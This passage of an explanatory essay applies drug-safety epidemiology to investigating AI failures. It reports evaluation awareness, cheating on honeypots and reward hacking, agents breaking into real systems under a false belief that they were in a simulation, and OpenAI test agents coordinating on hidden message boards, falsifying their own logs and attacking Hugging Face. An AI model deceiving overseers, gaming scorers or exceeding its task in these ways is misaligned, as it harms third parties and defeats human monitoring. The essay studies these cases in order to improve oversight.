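| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
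| AIME (maths problems) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first measure shows what the model can work out when asked, which may be more than it notices during a task. Most tests were recognizable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Some real conversations also look like tests, mostly because people are trying out the model's abilities or want help with schoolwork. A model that behaves differently whenever it sees signs of a test will therefore behave differently with some real users too.

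The second and third measures depend on what the model writes down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that this had shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for barely estimating the size or direction of the resulting change in behaviour. If awareness made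 the model behave better in those 43% of transcripts, the audit makes the model look better than it is, and if awareness made it behave worse, the audit is too harsh.

Outside evaluators face the same uncertainty. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions one that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Experiments that change what the model believes

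One way to measure how awareness of a test affects a model is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. In some runs the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cut that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

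The post calls the work very tentative. It covers a single environment, chosen because an earlier study had found this line the most telling change. Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. The post's author thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, another Claude model, even though it cheated about a third as often on a set of honeypots. A low failure rate on honeypots may therefore partly measure how well a model spots them.

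The added line also both announces a test and hints at what the test measures. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI separated the two in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied agents that meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task and have to decide how to respond. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true objective changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false objective changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

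The same study compared models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose, though this is only a correlation. So a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

If telling an agent that it is being tested doesn't change its behaviour, awareness may still matter a great deal, because the agent may already have worked out that it was in a test. Suppressing the awareness avoids this problem. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how researchers working on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used activation steering to weaken internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training. When they weakened a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

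This is better evidence that recognising a test can suppress bad behaviour. But a feature for suspicious content presumably does more than detect tests. It may also help the model detect a scam or a forged document, so a model without it might behave worse with real users.

In another case, treating a situation as simulated was associated with more harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the institute's researchers re-ran the exercise in simulated copies, the model again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and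 colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026).

It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So when it wrote that it was in a simulation, this may have been more an excuse for attacking than the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Telling a model that nothing is real is risky in any case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

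### Replaying real conversations

The main remedy is to test models on real conversations. In a method they call deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues pick messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and have the new model write the next answer. Automated judges then count the answers that show each kind of misbehaviour, and the share that do is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same judges to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

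As the table above shows, GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests about as often as it did real ones. But it was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue text written by an older one, which might give it an extra clue that it is being tested.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use. Its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

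For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. A much simpler forecast, that each rate would match the previous model's, did about as well overall. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it was closer for eight.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why forecasts failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A failure can therefore nearly disappear in a replay for reasons unrelated to the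 model recognising a test.

Replay can also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion runs a day, a failure just below that rate would still occur about 5,000 times daily. Misbehaviour nobody has thought to look for would have to be more common, at about one in 35,000, to be found reliably. The researchers assume that their audit notices anything that appears ten times, and a sample of 700,000 answers would contain about 20 cases at that rate, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as importance sampling does, but they have not tested this.

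Privacy protections also limit which failures can appear. The researchers used conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. Removing a name may also remove part of what triggers a failure, since small changes in wording can matter a great deal. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file, so a failure triggered by an uploaded spreadsheet could not have appeared.

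Outsiders can't use these conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change real files and accounts. In a study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a language model simulated the tools' responses. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick the real session from a pair, and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A stronger model might still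 find clues that GPT-5.4 missed.

A different approach is to filter descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods out of the training data so that models don't learn about them. Cam (2026) suggests this in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, but acknowledges that the case for it so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument.

### What a re-test without failures means

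If the engineers rebuild the server agent's situation and run it 30,000 times, and no database is deleted, the cause may be missing from the rebuilt version, the deletion may be too rare to show up, or the agent may have recognised that it was being tested.

If the engineers can also replay the saved context exactly, any difference from the original can't be due to the model recognizing the test. A clean result then means that the failure is rare or that its cause lay outside the record, for example because another version of the model had handled the request. Thirty thousand clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 10,000. With access to the parameters, the engineers can calculate how likely the model was to start the deletion command at that point in the saved context. If the probability was one in a million, they shouldn't expect to see the command again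 in 30,000 runs. If the probability is much lower in the rebuilt context than in the saved one, rarity alone doesn't explain the clean result, because the rebuilding has changed something that affects whether the model starts the command.

Investigators can check the rebuilt version by replaying failures whose rate in real use is already known, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations. If these failures appear at their usual rate, the set-up can reproduce at least that kind of failure. If they don't, the clean runs are weak evidence about the deletion.

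How much recognition could hide depends on how often it happens. Suppose the agent recognises a test in a share *a* of runs and never fails in those, while it fails at its normal rate in the rest. After *n* clean runs, the upper bound on the normal rate is then

3 / (n × (1 − a))

With three million clean runs, the bound is 1 in a million if the agent never recognises the test, 2 in a million if it recognises it half the time, and 100 in a million if it recognises it 99% of the time. If it always recognises the test, the runs set no bound. The engineers can't fix this by discarding runs in which the agent mentions a test, because it may recognise others without mentioning it.

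Investigators can check whether the deletions stopped because the agent recognised the test by removing the clues and leaving the suspected cause in place. If the deletions return, recognition is the likely reason they stopped. Investigators can look for a missing cause by restoring something the rebuilt version lacked, such as the company's real backup schedule. But a real schedule also makes the situation look less like a test, so either explanation could account for the deletions returning. A second arm could restore an equally realistic document unrelated to backups. If the deletions return only with the schedule, the missing cause was probably in the schedule. If they return in both arms, the agent had probably been recognising the test.

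## Can the timing of failures in usage records reveal a trigger?

Even if no re-test produces a failure, a company still has records of the failures that real users encountered. A model with a billion runs a day may fail severely a dozen times in a month, and the records may show exactly when. Drug safety has two designs for such data, the case-crossover design and the self-controlled case series. Both study only people who had the event, and compare different times in each person's history. A person's genes and other lasting traits stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between those times.

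### Looking back from the event

Maclure proposed the case-crossover design in 1991. For each person who had the event, the researcher compares their exposure shortly before it with their exposure during an earlier period of the same length. *Self-Controlled Designs in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hong Kong study of whether the antibiotic clarithromycin triggers heart attacks. The study compared the 14 days before each heart attack with up to 100 earlier 14-day periods.

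The arithmetic is simplest with one earlier period. Suppose 100 people had heart attacks:

| | Took the antibiotic in the earlier period | Did not take it in the earlier period |
|---|---|---|
| Took it just before the heart attack | 3 | 12 |
| Did not take it just before | 4 | 81 |

The 84 people whose exposure was the same in both periods provide no information about timing. The other 16 took the antibiotic in only one period, and if it is harmless, each was equally likely to have taken it in either. Of these, 12 took it in the period just before the event and 4 in the earlier period. Dividing the first number by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.

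### Ten children with meningitis

The self-controlled case series works in the other direction, from the exposure to the events that follow. Farrington, Whitaker and Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie, in *Epidemiological overview*, trace it to a 1992 meeting in London about a suspicion that Urabe, a strain of live mumps virus used in some measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines, caused viral meningitis. Investigators needed an answer quickly and did not know exactly which population the hospital cases came from. In 1995, Farrington published a method that needed only the cases.

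Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005), in *The self-controlled case series method*, work through the data from Oxford, where ten children had viral meningitis in their second year of life. Based on earlier studies and the time the virus takes to multiply, the researchers chose days 15 to 35 after vaccination as the risk period. Nine of the children spent 21 days of that year in the risk period and 344 days outside it. Five of the nine fell ill during the 21 days, so

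rate ratio = (5/21) / (4/344) ≈ 20

For a child with e₁ days at risk and e₀ other days, the chance that a single illness falls in the risk period is

ρe₁ / (ρe₁ + e₀)

where ρ is the rate ratio. The child's own susceptibility does not appear because it raises the rate equally on all days. If the vaccine were harmless, ρ would be 1 and the chance would be 21/365, or about 6%.

However, age varies within each child's year. Nine of the ten illnesses and all the risk periods occurred in the first half of that year. Adjusting for age lowered the ratio to 12.0 (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 48.3). The tenth child had no risk period that year but helped to show how meningitis varied with age. The estimate depended on how finely the researchers divided age, rising to 16 with 32 age groups. Ten cases were enough to show a strong association but too few to measure it precisely. The wider investigation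 confirmed the link, and the UK changed the composition of its MMR vaccines.

### What the designs assume

Maclure and Mittleman (2000) concluded from the first decade of case-crossover studies that the design works best when the exposure is intermittent, its effect is immediate and brief, and the outcome is abrupt. The exposure can also be permanent, as vaccination is, if the extra risk soon passes.

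The case series also assumes that an event doesn't change later exposure. Whitaker and colleagues illustrate the problem with oral polio vaccine and intussusception, in which a baby's bowel folds into itself. Doctors are unlikely to vaccinate a baby who is still recovering, so few cases occur just before a vaccination. In the 14 days before the third dose, the rate was 0.18 times the usual rate. Including those days in the baseline made the baseline rate too low, which made the vaccine look riskier. Separating them from the baseline lowered the rate ratio for days 14 to 27 after the dose from 2.14 to 1.91, and later analyses did not confirm the association.

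The event must not end the observation period, either. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* had this problem because some patients died soon after the event. The case-crossover design avoids both problems if it uses only periods before the event.

### Choosing the subject and the exposure

Searches in December 2026 found no published study that applies either design to AI usage records, so using them this way is a proposal. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest work. It analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was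 sentient. Like a case series, this analysis counts events in a short window after an exposure. But its baseline appears to pool all 19 users, so some of the increase may come from a few people whose conversations were romantic throughout.

Other researchers have treated a whole service as the subject. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots the same questions every day. Mistral's chatbot switched to a new version during the study. For five of eight measures, the values on the 16 days after the switch were either all higher or all lower than any value on the 14 days before it. These measures came from answers to test questions, but a company could compare the failures in its records before and after a change in the same way.

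The right subject depends on the suspected trigger:

| Suspected trigger | Subject | Comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update | The whole service | Failures per run before and after it | Other things may change at the same time |
| A new tool | One agent task | Tool use just before the failure and earlier in the task | Agents may use the tool more as a task goes on |
| Stored memory | One user's account | Failures per run with memory on and off | Users may switch it off after a failure |
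| A very long conversation | One conversation | Failures per reply before and after the 50th reply | The long part always comes last |

Suppose engineers examine 30 agent tasks that ended in failure. In ten of them, the agent used a new tool in the last ten steps before the failure but not in an earlier block of ten steps. In two, it used the tool only in the earlier block. The odds ratio is 10/2, or 5. If the tool were harmless, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of about 0.04.

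That calculation assumes that agents use the tool equally often early and late in a task. The engineers can check this by examining the same steps in tasks that did not fail, an extension that Bots and colleagues call the case-time-control design. Suppose twice as many of those tasks used the tool only in the later block as used it only in the earlier one. The corrected odds ratio would then be 5/2, or 2.5. A harmless tool would produce a split of at least ten to two about 18% of the time, so the evidence against the tool would be weak.

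Long conversations are harder to study this way. Salmani and Lewis point out that in several known cases of harm, the harmful response was rarely the first, and a Belgian man's conversations with a chatbot lasted six weeks before his suicide. But a conversation's 60th reply always comes after its 10th, so we can't use the records to separate the effect of length from anything else that builds up, such as the user's distress.

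If the model is the drug and the user the patient, researchers also need health records. *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness* (Aarhus University) reports a search of Danish psychiatric records that found 38 patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed. UCSF (2026) announced a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. With such data, a case-crossover study could compare a patient's chatbot use just before a psychiatric crisis with their use in earlier weeks. However, someone who is becoming ill may sleep badly and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the illness caused the chatbot use. Psychosis can also develop gradually, which leaves no clear date to look back from.

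### Twelve failures and one update

Suppose a company finds 12 severe failures in its records. Eight happened after an update, although only 10% of the recorded usage came after it. The rate ratio is

(8/0.1) / (4/0.9) = 18

If the failure rate did not change, each failure had a 10% chance of falling after the update. The probability that at least eight of the 12 would do so is the sum of the binomial probabilities for eight to 12:

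Σ C(12, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(12−k) ≈ 0.0000034

That is about one in 290,000. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio is about 4.8 to 82. The rate almost certainly rose, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

A rate ratio does not show how common the failures are, but a company can work that out by counting its runs. If the records cover ten billion runs, the company found eight failures per billion runs after the update and about 0.4 per billion before it. Even at the higher rate, three million test runs would have only about a 2% chance of producing one failure.

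If the engineers picked this update out of ten because the most failures followed it, they need to correct for that choice, just as they would for testing many instructions. The corrected probability would still be only about 0.00003.

The calculation is not valid if the failures are not independent. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a detector for chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or encouraging a user to replace human relationships. In one collection of conversations, the behaviours persisted from one reply to the next far more often than they would have if each reply were independent. If the eight failures after the update came from only two conversations, and the four earlier failures came from four separate conversations, the company has six events, two of them after the update. The rate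 ratio then falls to 4.5 and the probability rises to 0.11.

Counting only the first failure in each conversation avoids this. Vaccine researchers similarly treated a child's repeated hospital admissions for convulsions within 72 hours as a single episode.

### Patches, departures and publicity

Severe failures often lead a company to change its product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, after public backlash and major lawsuits. If a cluster of failures prompts an update, the failure rate will probably look lower afterwards even if the update does nothing, just as patients who stop a drug when their symptoms are worst tend to improve anyway. The company can treat the days just before the update as a separate period, but it has to decide how far back the cluster goes.

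The opposite error occurs when a company withdraws an update because of failures, since the failures then determine when the exposed period ends. If failures arrive at a steady rate and the company always withdraws an update at its second failure, dividing the two failures by the usage up to that point gives, on average, twice the true rate.

A user may also leave after a harmful answer, or the company may close the account, which leaves little later usage to compare. A case-crossover study still works because it needs only the usage records from before the failure. This matters less when studying a whole service, because one user's departure hardly affects total usage.

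But a service's users change over time, and so do their uses of it. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded conversations after September 2024 from its main analysis of the public WildChat collection because a surge of requests after that date looked automated. One template appeared in 44,020 conversations. If an update attracts users with riskier requests, failures per run will rise even if the model answers every request as before. Comparing similar kinds of use before and after the update reduces this problem, much as the meningitis researchers compared children of similar ages.

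Publicity can make failures look more common because more people report them. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched for news reports from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 articles that met their criteria appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. Suppose users report one failure in ten before an update, and half of all failures after it because the first one made headlines. The change in reporting alone would produce a rate ratio of 5, so a measured ratio of 18 would correspond to a true ratio of 3.6.

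A company can avoid depending on users' reports by running the same detector over all its records from both periods. Akpinar and colleagues used a simple classifier to screen every reply and a language model to judge only the suspicious ones, which reduced language model use on WildChat by 97.1%. In a test against human labels, the combined detector caught about three quarters of the behaviours. Missed failures don't bias the rate ratio if the detector misses the same share in both periods, but an update that changes the model's style might change that share.

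False alarms bias the rate ratio. If the detector adds 100 false alarms, spread evenly over all usage, the company will count 18 apparent failures after the update and 94 before it. The rate ratio then drops from 18 to 1.7. Someone therefore has to check every flagged case, preferably without knowing its date.

### Separating an update from its date

Even with perfect detection, the exact test shows only that the failure rate changed. If everyone receives the update on the same day, its effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed then. Whitaker and colleagues describe the same problem for vaccinations that all happen at once. Unexposed subjects can help, as the tenth child did in Oxford, so a company could leave some accounts on the old version for a while.

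Suppose half of the usage after the release date stays on the old version and all eight later failures occur on the new one. If the two versions were equally safe, the probability of a split this uneven in either direction would be 1/128. News coverage, the season and new kinds of requests would affect both groups. If the company also chose at random which accounts stayed on the old version, the comparison would be a randomised trial.

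The company has to arrange this before it suspects the update. Once eight severe failures point to the new version, keeping half of the users on it to collect more evidence would be a rechallenge without their consent. Engineers can instead withdraw the update and replay the failed conversations on both versions in isolation.

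## What does one unrepeatable incident prove, and when should it prompt action?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody can rerun the incident, because more than a thousand agents had influenced one another, Hugging Face has cut off the access they gained, and OpenAI has locked away the model that drove the attack. A dozen dated failures can suggest that an update caused them, but this was a single event, so investigators had to rely on the records it left.

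### Four claims about one incident

Saying that a model caused an incident can mean any of four things, and a complete log is much stronger evidence for some of them than for others.

| Claim | What a complete log contributes |
|---|---|
| The model produced the output | Proof |
| Something in the context triggered the output | A list of suspects |
| The output injured someone | Proof of the output, but seldom of the injury |
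| It will happen again at some rate | Proof that the rate is above zero |

A genuine log shows that the model produced the output as surely as a urinary stone made of the suspected drug shows that the drug caused the stone. It does not show what the model would have done if one line of the context had been missing. Evidence that the output caused harm usually has to come from outside the log. If an agent deletes a database, the missing database is proof enough, but if a user dies after months of talking to a chatbot, even a complete log of what the chatbot wrote can't show whether the user would have lived without those conversations.

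The log is weakest as evidence of how often the incident would recur. If a company has run 1,000 comparable tests and one ended in an incident, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The real uncertainty is wider, because people usually start counting only after an incident has caught their attention, and they can then choose which tests to call comparable. Counting agents instead of incidents doesn't help. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but they had been reading the same messages, so their actions are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

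### What the investigators examined

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used, and they planned the attack there.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

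Three people could not read all of that in six days, so they had the model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing malicious acts too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. A log can prove what a model did only if the model could not edit it, and these agents had worked out how to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained such false entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of the technique. They think larger deceptions are unlikely, partly because they found no intermediate cases, but they could not rule them out.

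### Why the agents attacked

In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing solutions to the test. The August investigation instead found that learning about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, was the main motive for around 60% of the 100 agents it analysed, all of which joined during the busiest hour. Finding solutions or records of other attempts was the main motive for roughly 30%. Most had more than one motive, as 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records, and 21 wanted to help other agents.

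The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The motive affects the remedy, because better protection for the solutions would not have stopped an agent that wanted to study the scorer.

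Wijk and colleagues call these results preliminary. They had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The 100 agents all joined in the same hour, so they may not represent the other 600. The investigators also could not run the main model, so they could read its stated reasons but not test them by changing its context.

The evidence that the agents weren't simply confused about the rules was stronger. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and in the 10 to 30 transcripts checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

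### The search for a trigger

By chance, the incident included something like a rechallenge. An earlier group of agents had built a message board in the same software store. In early July their activity crashed the store, and OpenAI paused some tests and rebuilt it, which erased the board. About a day after testing resumed, new agents with no memory of the old board had started another. This is good evidence that the set-up encouraged unauthorised communication, but much weaker evidence about the attack on Hugging Face, which happened only once.

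Another clue is which tasks the agents discussed on the board. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that can't finish a task keep searching for longer, which gives them more time to find the board and more reason to use it.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during such tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This is the closest anyone has come to a dechallenge, but OpenAI's summary omits the rates and the number of runs, and the comparison changed the software and the instructions together. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become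 more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, but the outside investigation did not cover training.

OpenAI also could not rerun the agents and treat the result as a fresh trial, because earlier runs can leave behind material that affects later ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a model in a separate test found key material left by earlier agents and used it to create an administrator credential.

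### The Naranjo questions for an AI incident

An investigator can adapt the Naranjo checklist for drug reactions to cases like this. The version below keeps the original point values, but it is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it. The last column addresses whether the message board caused the attack on Hugging Face.

| Naranjo question | Version for an AI incident | Does it carry over? | July 2026 |
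|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | Have earlier reports shown conclusively that this trigger causes this failure? | Yes | No: 0 |
| 2. Order of events | Did the failure begin after the trigger entered the context? | Yes, and a log gives the exact order | Yes: +2 |
| 3. Recovery after stopping | Is the failure rarer in runs without the trigger? | Changes into a comparison of many runs | Not tested: 0 |
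| 4. Return after restarting | Same comparison as question 3 | Fails as a separate question if contexts are fresh | Not tested: 0 |
| 5. Other causes | Could other text, the training or a software fault have caused it alone? | Yes, with different suspects | Yes: −1 |
| 6. Placebo | Does the failure also occur with neutral text in place of the trigger? | Changes, and becomes easy to test if replay is possible | Not tested: 0 |
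| 7. Toxic concentration | None | Fails, because text has no known toxic level | 0 |
| 8. Dose | Is the failure more common when the trigger is longer, stronger or more frequent? | Yes, but effects may level off or reverse | Unknown: 0 |
| 9. Similar reaction before | Has this model or a related one failed similarly with a similar trigger? | Changes, because a related model is a different subject | Yes: +1 |
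| 10. Objective evidence | Do records that the model could not alter confirm the failure? | Changes, because the model may have edited its own log | Yes: +1 |

The total is 3, which makes the board a "possible" cause. Question 9 scores a point because the earlier agents had used their own board to share ways of reaching the internet. A stricter rater might consider this too different from attacking another company, which would lower the total to 2. For question 10, The Decoder cites Hugging Face's forensic analysis, which counted roughly 17,600 automated actions.

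If the unsolvable tasks are the suspected cause instead, most answers stay the same and the result is again "possible". The checklist can't show which of the two causes was responsible, or account for the possibility that both were necessary. It also can't include the 47-fold difference between unsolved tasks and the rest, because Naranjo's questions concern one patient and don't compare exposed subjects with unexposed ones.

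### Acting on a case report

Medicines have often been withdrawn on evidence no better than this. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified the best evidence available before each withdrawal. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), that evidence was case reports, although this category also included case-control studies. The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, of which there were only 26.

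These figures show what regulators and companies did, not whether they were right. The review left out drugs that stayed on sale despite similar reports, so it can't show how often a case report is a false alarm. Action was also uneven and slow. Regulators or companies withdrew 179 products in only one country each. The median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years.

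Most case reports lead to no further research. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) cites an earlier survey by Loke's group of 63 published reports of suspected reactions. Almost six years after publication, nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies had supported only three. The 2024 paper followed 56 newer suspicions, identified by searching databases for drugs with unusually many reports of some event, and found no study that confirmed any of them.

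An AI company that has saved the context of a failure has less excuse than drug researchers for leaving a report unexamined. It can often run the first tests the same day, whereas a proper drug study can take years and many patients.

It can also act before the results arrive. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, H the harm that would follow during the investigation if it is, and C the cost of a pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

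p × H > C

Suppose a week's pause costs $1 million, and the suspected fault would do $50 million of damage in that week. The company should pause if it thinks the fault is more than 2% likely to be real, so a rating of "possible" could easily be enough. Removing the feature permanently would cost more and require stronger evidence, which the company can collect during the pause. One incident gives only a rough idea of the damage, because that depends on how often the failure will recur, but if the harm could be catastrophic, even a low estimate may justify a short pause.

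### When numbers outweigh unease

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, the company explained its decision to release it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy to check this. The company released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

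OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28. It also promised to let qualitative warnings block future releases even when the metrics looked favourable. Like case reports, the testers' comments were few and hard to quantify, but they concerned a fault that the larger tests did not measure, so a favourable average on those tests could not refute them. However, this fault was common enough for users to notice within days, so the speed of the rollback is weak evidence of how quickly a company would recognise a rare one.

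In the Hugging Face case, too, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, before the attack, but the leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running its monitors on these tests.

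OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Unlike in a randomisation test, staff start by assuming danger, which makes sense when a pause causes little disruption and an agent can do a great deal of harm within hours.

### What the reporting rules require

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report serious incidents. They must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is ten days. An indirect link also counts. In an example from draft guidance that the European Commission published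 in September 2025, a system misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to harm the patient.

The article also says that, before it informs the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An urgent repair can easily do this, as xAI's removal of several sets of instructions after the Grok incident shows. Saving an exact copy first would let a company make the repair and keep the evidence. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no separate standard for the causal link.

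California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident require actual harm; a loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law does not state how certain the developer must be of the cause. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Whether the July incident qualifies is debatable. The agents falsified records during a test of hacking, which was not meant to elicit deception, but they did so mainly to fool an automated scorer.

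Neither law makes the duty to report depend on how likely the failure is to recur. That is sensible, since a single incident can't show how likely that is, but pooled reports might. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system with government involvement, modelled on those for medicines and transport. Reports would be mandatory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for lesser harms. The system could also collect near misses, such as the message board that OpenAI's team saw in May. They warn that broad or vague duties could discourage people from taking part or bury useful reports under poor ones.

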